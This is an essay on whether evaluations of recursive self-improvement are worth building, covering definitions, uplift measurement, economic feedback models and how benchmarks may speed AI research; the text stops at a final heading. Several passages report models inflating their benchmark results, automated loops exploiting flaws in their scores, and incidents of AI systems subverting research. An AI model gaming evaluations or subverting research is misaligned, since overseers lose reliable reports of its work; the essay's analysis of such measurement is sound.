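# Are evaluations of recursive self-improvement worth building?

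## The choice and the terms needed to understand it

AI research, often called "AI R&D", is the work of developing and improving AI systems: inventing training methods, writing the code to try them, running experiments on large numbers of chips, and interpreting the results. It includes engineering and safety research. People used to do all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. This trend is called AI research automation.

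I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in the mid-1960s that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the later name for this feedback, in which more capable AI speeds up the making of still more capable AI. Good was speculating, but today the leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. In its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives several reasons to watch how far this goes. It warns that faster progress could bring forward capabilities useful for cyber or biological attacks, and could outpace the work of assessing risks and testing safety measures.

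Some people want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research. They could build a recursive self-improvement (RSI) evaluation, which tests how well AI systems do AI research or how close they are to sustaining a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Such tests take money and scarce expertise, and they may help developers build the self-improving AI that worries the testers. The choice is whether to spend that money and expertise on these tests or on trials, surveys, better company records or outside investigators.

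### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. The first is finding and ranking ideas. For example, a team might suspect that a model learns mathematics faster if it sees the hardest problems late in training, and decide to test this before its other ideas. The second stage is designing the experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. The third is running the experiment. This can be as simple as starting the program, but a large run spreads across many machines, and someone has to watch for failures and step in. The fourth is analysis, in which the team works out whether the change helped or the result was luck. The answer usually suggests what to try next.

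At the companies, these stages map loosely onto two jobs. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the experiment code, fix bugs, keep runs from crashing and assemble datasets. The report also notes that a research organisation has to raise money, hire people and get hardware, which most accounts of automation leave out.

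*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a much more detailed breakdown, listing over sixty tasks in six categories. Its title refers to the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still leads the work and AI speeds up parts of it; at 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Although Epoch admits that the ratings are subjective, the list is useful because it guards against extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. For example, adapting a small language model is a convenient test task, but it is less representative of AI research and development than coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion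 for success.

AI has gone furthest in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, but AI also does much of the running and troubleshooting. In one incident at the company, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

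The evidence on ideas is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it and designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Six months later, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a weaker result. Two leading models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gains. The results may differ partly because a week's work by two people is easier to beat than a published method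 that had already improved on a strong baseline. The developers of both models have since released newer ones. For now, according to AISI, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

How much of this counts as RSI depends on who is using the term. In a short note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, distinguish three usages. They write that everyone agrees RSI involves feedback from models' capabilities to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback it takes.

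Some people count any feedback as recursive self-improvement, and the note lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among them. This definition is easy to apply but excludes very little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement. Engineers, for example, have long designed computer chips on computers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which a gain must strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. A model that rewrites a program fifty times, making it faster each time, has improved itself only if the faster program helps produce a model that is better at such work.

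Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, where the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, which raises yearly growth from a little over threefold to eightfold. These figures aren't enough to establish RSI in this sense, because a single change of pace might be a step from one exponential to a steeper one, and more chips, money or staff could have caused it. Anyone who uses the term this way has to show that the growth rate keeps rising and that feedback from AI is driving the rise.

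Anthropic uses the most demanding definition, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. AISI uses the term similarly, for AI research that needs no human intervention.

Full autonomy and accelerating growth can each occur without the other, so they aren't points on a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in criticizing Good's original argument. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could carry out every part of AI research while progress slows down. Growth could also keep accelerating for years while people still choose the research directions, if AI makes everything downstream fast enough. A test of autonomy could therefore give a clear result without showing whether growth is accelerating.

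Whether RSI is already happening at Anthropic depends on the definition. Claude writes most of the company's code, and in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but suppose it is right. If any feedback counts, RSI has been happening for some time. If RSI means full autonomy, it is not happening, because people still choose the goals and Anthropic states that it has not reached that point. If RSI means faster-than-exponential growth, we can't tell from either figure, because neither measures how much the extra output improves the next model. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

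A funder who commissions "an RSI evaluation" without choosing among these meanings could easily get a sound evaluation of something other than what they wanted to know. The two METR researchers decided to stop using RSI as a technical term and to ask how strong the feedback is. That seems the right choice, because strength can vary by degree, while a yes-or-no answer about RSI mostly reflects the definition. It won't remove all disagreement. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants saw the use of AI in research as the start of the loop that Good imagined, while others compared it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Their report warns that new data may not be enough to bring the two groups together, because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works.

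### The methods on offer

Four broad ways of measuring compete for the effort:

- Research-task benchmarks give AI systems a fixed set of tasks drawn from AI research and score the results, and most dedicated RSI evaluations, including the one by Owen and Bye, take this form.
- Trials and surveys estimate uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI help than without it, either by comparing work done under both conditions or by asking the people concerned.
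- Company records cover what developers can count in the course of their own work, such as the three quantities in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its computing power goes.
- Outside investigations send independent researchers into a company to examine internal data and question staff, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found the company improving its models about twice as fast as before.

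The boundaries are loose. An investigator will read company records and staff surveys, and a company may run a benchmark on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The decision and who faces it

The choice among these methods depends on how much understanding a measurement gives, how much acceleration it causes, and what else the same effort could have achieved.

Measuring recursive self-improvement is useful because the result could change a decision. Economists call this the value of information. Chan and colleagues give the examples of a company that may need to know whether its human reviewers are keeping up with the output of its AI systems, and a government that may be considering a legal minimum of human involvement in AI research. If the company would hire the same number of reviewers whatever the result, the measurement has little value for that decision, however accurate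 it is.

Acceleration harm is any harm a measurement does by making AI capabilities advance sooner than they otherwise would. A task realistic enough to test whether AI can do research may also be a good task for AI to practise on. Findings can also help rivals. Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Chan and colleagues leave open whether acceleration would be good or bad overall, since it would also bring forward the benefits of AI, and much depends on whether defences and safety research speed up to the same degree. They suspect that safety may lag because it is harder to measure. Someone who expects safety to keep pace will judge acceleration harm to be small, perhaps zero, and can then decide using only the other two questions.

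The methods differ greatly in the effort they require. Chan and colleagues class benchmarks and staff surveys among the most straightforward measurements for a company that wants to compare progress in safety and capabilities research, and randomised trials as much more work. Even a benchmark can take a lot of computing and labour. Owen and Bye describe one that gave each of two models 3,000 hours of processor time, and researchers then had to check every submission by hand because the models had inflated their results. METR's investigation at Anthropic occupied a small team for eleven weeks, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Each of these projects needs people who can judge AI research well, and they are probably scarcer than processor time.

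Different parties can answer the three questions differently without any of them being wrong. Outside evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI have expertise but little access to the companies. Information about automation inside the companies comes almost entirely from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases". Benchmarks may appeal to evaluators partly because they can build them without asking a company for its records. Evaluators' access could improve, since Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

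A company has the records close at hand, so it can count its researchers and account for its computing power fairly easily. It gains commercially from a test that helps its own models improve and loses when a disclosure helps a competitor, while any wider harm from faster progress falls largely on other people. Left to these incentives, a company would probably build plenty of research tests and publish too little of what it learns from them.

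Funders, who hold no records, can move money between methods and bring together groups that would not otherwise cooperate. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supports work on RSI at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and hopes IST will bring companies, evaluators and government officials together on the technical questions.

Governments can ask for information that companies would never publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, on matters such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. Toner and colleagues warn that a dramatic acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems were already in use, although participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely extreme scenarios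 are. A government that takes this warning seriously has reason to spend considerably more on early access to the inside of a company than on another public benchmark.

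## Deciding what to measure

Access to a company's records helps only an investigator who knows which quantity to look for. People who discuss AI research automation often confuse four of them, which can have very different values at the same company on the same day:

- Task success is how often, or how well, an AI system completes a defined piece of research work, such as making a training program run faster.
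- Labour speed-up is the uplift that researchers get from AI.
- Overall speed-up is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they would without that help.
- Feedback strength is how much an improvement in one generation of models adds to the improvement in the next.

Whether progress can keep accelerating by itself depends on feedback strength, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Task success is the easiest, but large gains in it may add little to feedback strength.

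### From task success to faster progress

Suppose AI makes 60% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, because the unchanged work still takes 40 and the rest takes 6. The whole project is about 2.2 times faster. Even a thousandfold speed-up on the 60% would only cut the project to about 40 hours, and no speed-up there could make the whole project more than 2.5 times faster. A tester who timed the AI only on tasks from the 60% would correctly report a tenfold gain but miss this limit.

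The AI may also do worse on the real 60% than it does on a test. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a technology writer arguing a case, and some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on one scale into horizons on another, but only a very large error would explain all of it.

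Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates overall progress from one company's code output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as useful as the old. Under a standard economic formula, eight times the code then makes researchers 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. This formula allows a larger gain than the arithmetic above because it lets researchers shift toward work that has become faster. For example, they might run three quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold rise is some evidence that the proportions can change.

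The argument is weakest in how it counts code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's more cautious estimates to about 2. Nate Rush, a colleague, thinks that verbose code and low-value code could together invalidate the argument. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the chips are already busy, a team that finishes its code sooner still has to wait to run it. To allow for this, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. If the supply of chips stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up AI progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. The 2.2 in the first example becomes 1.5. To double the overall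 pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. The weights are guesses, but they explain how Anthropic could state in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace while its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

### Faster progress without feedback

Even a correct figure for overall speed-up doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent it, and so can more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under Greenblatt's weights multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI's contribution doesn't change.

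Even if investigators rule out every other cause, they will have measured only how much AI contributes now. Feedback strength concerns how that contribution changes as models improve. If AI doubled the pace of research and better models added nothing further, progress would be twice as fast but would not keep accelerating.

### The economists' model

Cunningham and colleagues split feedback strength into parts that companies could measure. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is high when training an AI system to a given capability takes little computing power. By one measure, training a system to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took one seven-hundredth as long by 2026.

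Efficiency and the computing power used in training together determine how capable a model is. Capable models, human researchers and experimental computing power all contribute to research effort. That effort further improves efficiency, which makes later models more capable.

Each link has a strength, which economists call an elasticity: the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the whole loop. The model also has a shorter loop, in which past gains in efficiency make further gains easier or harder to find. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, so growth speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. If the sum is below one, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

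In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found the short loop to be well below one, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. In AI, the loop through capability has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition to suit the available data:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

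The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort that produces it. By the paper's estimates, both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Across past models, tripling the computing power used in training has added about seven points, and the paper assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency would add the same amount. The paper's formula uses natural logarithms, so it takes this rate as 6.5 points, the gain from a 2.7-fold increase.

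The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then check how close Anthropic has come to the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later company survey, staff estimated a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087). Reaching the threshold on average would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. The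 real shortfall is probably larger, because the survey concerned people's output, and labour is only one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's weights, the 9% falls to just under 5%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If uplift had doubled from two to four over only the last four ECI points, the response would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response to be increasing.

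The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate listed in the paper, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would double and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%. But effort has probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. The 6.5 may also be too high, since some algorithmic gains have their full effect only in larger training runs, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not carry out. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for its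 result.

### The least-known inputs

The paper has almost no evidence on the middle term, which is how research effort responds to capability. Uplift studies usually compare people who have AI with people who don't, but estimating this term requires measuring the difference that a slightly better AI makes.

The response to capability can be estimated indirectly from a company's accounts. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share that goes to an input shows how much research depends on that input. The response to capability then equals the share spent on running AI models for research, multiplied by a number for how far a more capable model can stand in for running more copies of a weaker one. Existing estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the entire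 budget would fall slightly short. These estimates rest partly on a 2023 study of older models, so they may no longer hold, but they suggest that knowing the share spent on running AI could narrow the range a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on that share.

They ask companies for information that would fill three large gaps. First, they want to know how much computing power companies have used to train each model since 2024, so that they can estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Second, they want research spending broken down into staff, data, experiments and running AI models, with staff counted by seniority and role. Third, they want direct measures of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances and its performance on real training problems.

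A company could find out how much it needs more computing power by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but few would disrupt their research that much. The paper suggests instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expect little from extra researchers alone but a lot from both together, a lack of computing power is limiting progress, and it would also limit the gains from faster AI labour.

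### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by a different route. Epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. Burtsev asks whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and calls the answer the recursive reproduction number:

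R = χ × a / σ

Gains grow from cycle to cycle when R = aχ/σ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In this formula, a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the benefit survives, R is 0.75. If a company improves its review and testing so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2, even though the AI itself is no better.

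Some sceptics consider such losses decisive, but the economists' model has no separate term for them. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that adding more agents and computing power brings more loss and repetition. In Burtsev's terms, χ would fall as activity grew. Measuring χ would mean following AI-generated ideas and code through to the next model and counting what lasted.

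Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If R is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, a gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however many staff or chips are added. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this delay as neglected, and derives that growth can head towards infinity in finite time only if the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. An evaluator who wants to know how sudden an acceleration could be therefore needs to record the length of development cycles, which companies could do quite easily.

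In Burtsev's model, fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for R to exceed 1, so even a steep graph of capabilities can't settle whether feedback is sustaining the growth. More chips and staff speed everything up without changing R. In one scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback still brings broadly human-level AI forward by almost three years and far more capable AI by 22 years. Progress may also look ordinary for some time after R passes 1. Burtsev chose the scenarios' values for illustration, so the specific years mean little, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

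A measurement at a single company can also miss an acceleration that several companies sustain together. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.7, and each gains a further 0.5 from the other's advances through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would, because their combined R is 1.2.

### Naam's case against an explosion

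*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the best-known recent sceptical argument, uses the economists' own model to claim that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research; each increase in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, so accelerating takes exponentially more computing power and money; and progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

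The model already includes diminishing returns, which lower the return to research. If efficiency grew only half as fast as research effort, the threshold would double to about 0.31. Even with diminishing returns, acceleration can sustain itself if research responds strongly enough to capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. So Naam's conclusion needs an estimate of how strongly research responds to capability, as well as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

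The published calibration implies a smaller shortfall than Naam's, a little under twofold with the survey figure and about threefold after the correction for labour. A shortfall of five to ten times, if it came entirely from the response to capability, would mean that an extra ECI point makes research only 1.5% to 3% more productive. That is possible, since the accounting method gives 2% for a company that spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, using a middling value for the other number. Whether the loop is close to the threshold or far from it therefore depends largely on the response to capability, the one input that nobody has measured well.

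The cost argument is strong against an acceleration from software alone. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. The argument is weaker against an acceleration funded by customers' spending. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let better AI raise revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. They leave this loop out of the calibration partly because it is slower.

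Later evidence has weakened Naam's point about the absence of acceleration more than his other points. Less than six weeks after he made it, METR published its finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. In any case, if Burtsev is right, a lack of visible acceleration would be only weak evidence that R is below 1.

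The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite of Naam. According to Smith, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where a proper test can take a large training run. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. A test that covered only the easily checked process would miss the coming stall.

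### How directly a method bears on the answer

Naam and the economists agree that they need better data, above all on how much more research gets done when AI gets slightly better. The most direct test would be to give comparable teams the same computing power but different generations of a model, and see how far each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability. A difference of one ECI point is probably too small for such a trial to detect, since research projects differ by far more than 15% for other reasons. Models five points apart would be easier to compare, because at the threshold the newer one would make research about twice as productive. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial with later models to see whether the effect of extra capability was growing.

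Other methods can reach the same number only by making assumptions. Burtsev points out that existing research benchmarks measure parts of the feedback loop, but not how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later development. Estimating that effect from a benchmark score requires estimating how success on the test translates into hours saved in real work, and then how much those hours help when chips are scarce. A method is more informative about feedback when it needs fewer of these steps and has better evidence for each.

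## How a measurement can speed up AI research

Developers can tune their systems to a test of research skill, train models on its tasks, or use its score to guide an automated search. High scores can attract investors and rivals, and publishing the methods can help competitors.

In every case, the harm comes only from acceleration that would not have happened without the measurement. If a company would have built an equally good test a month later, a public test saves the company at most a month.

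### Developers tune their systems to the test

Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a system to raise its score on a particular test. Suppose a team trains a small model on each of ten mixtures of data. If the team has a test of research skill, it can keep the mixture whose model scores highest and then try ten more, rather than choosing by coding scores or by impression. It can do this without training the model on the test's own tasks.

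People on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, debated whether benchmarks speed up AI research in a discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. One commenter said that benchmark work had been a core method of increasing capabilities for more than ten years of machine learning, and was at best a distraction for anyone who cares about safety. After objections, the commenter limited the claim to tests that companies have some reason to optimise for. But one person arguing the same side conceded that someone else would build the benchmarks anyway, so a safety researcher who abstained would save little but their own time. This implies that safety researchers who build benchmarks waste effort but do little to accelerate AI research.

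Another commenter listed four possible effects of a benchmark of quantum physics questions. Training on the questions might make a model smarter in general, or it might only teach the model physics trivia. The benchmark might help people discover by trial and error which algorithms work best. Or models might memorise the public questions, which would make the scores useless even for trial and error. Trivia and memorisation spoil the measurement without speeding up AI research. So an argument that a benchmark speeds up research has to show both that developers chase the score and that chasing it produces skill that carries over to other work.

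Direct evidence that measurements speed up AI research is hard to find. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving AI agents, observe that within months of a new benchmark's release, the best models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Developers optimising for the benchmarks would produce that pattern, but so would general progress. They also note that two recent coding benchmarks rank the leading models in opposite orders. DeepSWE, whose tasks models cannot have memorised, favours OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while FrontierCode, which grades whether code is good enough to merge, favours Anthropic's Claude. A company that adopted one of these as its target might end up with a different kind of coding model, but not necessarily any sooner, because a new benchmark can redirect effort that would otherwise have gone into raising scores on an old one.

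### Developers train models on the tasks

A task with an automatic grader can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes successful approaches more likely. Developers call the task and its surroundings a training environment. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, which features two people from the environment company Prime Intellect, advertises that one environment can serve for both evaluation and training.

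Start-ups now sell these environments to AI companies. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at both kinds of company. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and unusually complex software tasks can cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One start-up employee estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

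Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimates far lower spending of tens of millions of dollars a year for coding and computer use, and expects growth of three to five times into 2026. Wing has a stake in the market's growth because it led the main funding round for Bespoke Labs, which builds environments to train and test agents. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the company has raised $40 million, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

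Most of this money goes to coding and office work, but some sellers aim at AI research itself. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Preference Model among the sellers. Preference Model's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026) describes the company's business as "building automated ML research engineering" and calls the lack of high-quality environments the present bottleneck. SignalFire's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* is for engineers to build environments for machine learning research "with the goal to automate machine learning".

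At these prices, a free benchmark of 100 research tasks would save a company $200,000 at the top of the usual range, or $2 million at the exceptional rate. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research in 2026 was about $19 billion, so the saving hardly matters. Companies have more trouble getting good tasks than paying for them. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the hard part is managing the experts and checking their work as the number of tasks grows. Buyers most want graders that a model cannot cheat. They also want tasks that a model solves only some of the time, because it learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails.

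A good research evaluation needs a grader that models can't cheat, because cheating makes the scores false. It also needs tasks that some models pass and others fail, since otherwise it can't distinguish between them. An evaluator who spends months meeting both requirements has done much of the work that sellers of environments find hardest.

Researchers have already trained models on public AI research benchmarks. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) trained a small open model on two of them, MLE-bench and the NanoGPT speedrun. MLE-bench is OpenAI's set of machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and the speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model wrote a script for each task, and its reward was the script's score minus a penalty for running time. Within the same time budget,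 this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% across 20 of 22 MLE-bench tasks, and by 85.7% on NanoGPT. Both figures compare training methods on the benchmarks themselves, so they don't show whether either method made the model better at other research.

A common reply is that any one benchmark covers too little of a field to train a model well. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, agree that benchmarks written by people are too small for this, so they had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, match them to real datasets where needed, and write starting code and a grader for each. The tasks followed the format of MLGym, an existing benchmark for AI research agents, and 555 of them ran properly. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and the researchers trained three smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of its better attempts.

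The smaller models' average scores on MLGym rose by 6% to 9%. On a second benchmark, the largest of the three improved from 0.13 to 0.42, although scores varied widely between runs. MLGym's tasks contributed little as training material. The benchmark helped by supplying a format to copy and a score that showed whether the training had worked. Since the smaller models were imitating a stronger one, the experiment is better evidence that weaker developers can catch up than that the leaders can pull further ahead. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning instead to train models in the skills that MLE-bench measures.

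Benchmarks of AI research have become training material, but the documented cases are small and none comes from a leading company. The closest commercial evidence is from Prime Intellect, which pays bounties for building environments. According to Barber and Denain, the bounties cover well-known benchmarks and AI research tasks, including the NanoGPT speedrun. They also report that AI companies build some environments themselves, partly because they know AI research well and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Given that secrecy, the lack of a documented case at a leading company is weak evidence that leading companies don't train on these benchmarks.

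### Automated loops need a score

Programs now do some research without a person choosing among the results. They propose a change, try it, keep it if a score improves, and repeat. In *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Bhavsar describes a loop called autoresearch that made about 700 overnight attempts and kept 20 of the changes. These cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, and they still helped on a model twice as deep. A loop like this needs a score to decide which changes to keep. If the score came from a test of how well an agent does AI research, and the agent was rewriting itself, the RSI evaluation would be helping to drive the self-improvement it was meant to measure.

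Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving coding agent's tests limit how much it can improve. The agent edits its own program, runs a set of tests and keeps whichever version passes more. Once every version scores about the same, the agent can no longer use the scores to pick the best one. When the researchers ran a long search with a fixed evaluation, it stalled in this way.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators improve along with the agents. The search keeps its evaluators unchanged for a while so that scores stay comparable. At a checkpoint, it compares the current evaluator with challengers on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. If a challenger is reliably better, the search adopts it and erases the old evaluator's scores. Without the fixed examples, the evaluators could drift until higher scores no longer indicated real improvement.

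The gains were largest on work that has no simple test. With similar computing budgets, an agent developed this way had 39% of its papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, and one developed with a fixed evaluator had 22% accepted. Acceptance by AI reviewers is weak evidence that the papers were good, and one of the four reviewers came from the same system. On coding, the search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process). On mathematical proofs, a system built by hand still produced more answers that were fully correct. Iacob and colleagues call the results early, and none of the experiments involved building a leading AI model.

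The cost of a serious research evaluation limits how directly it could speed up AI research. Evaluations accounted for almost all the cost of running the Red Queen Gödel Machine. A benchmark like Owen and Bye's could not score thousands of attempts, because researchers had to read every submission. But it could replace the fixed examples, which are used only at checkpoints that become rarer as the search goes on. A slow, careful evaluation is therefore safer than a fast one, though not entirely safe.

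Bad tests also hold these loops back. Bhavsar points out that a loop will exploit a flaw in its score as readily as it will solve the task. An evaluator who fixes such flaws improves the measurement, but also removes one way for the loop to go in a useless direction.

### High scores attract money and rivals

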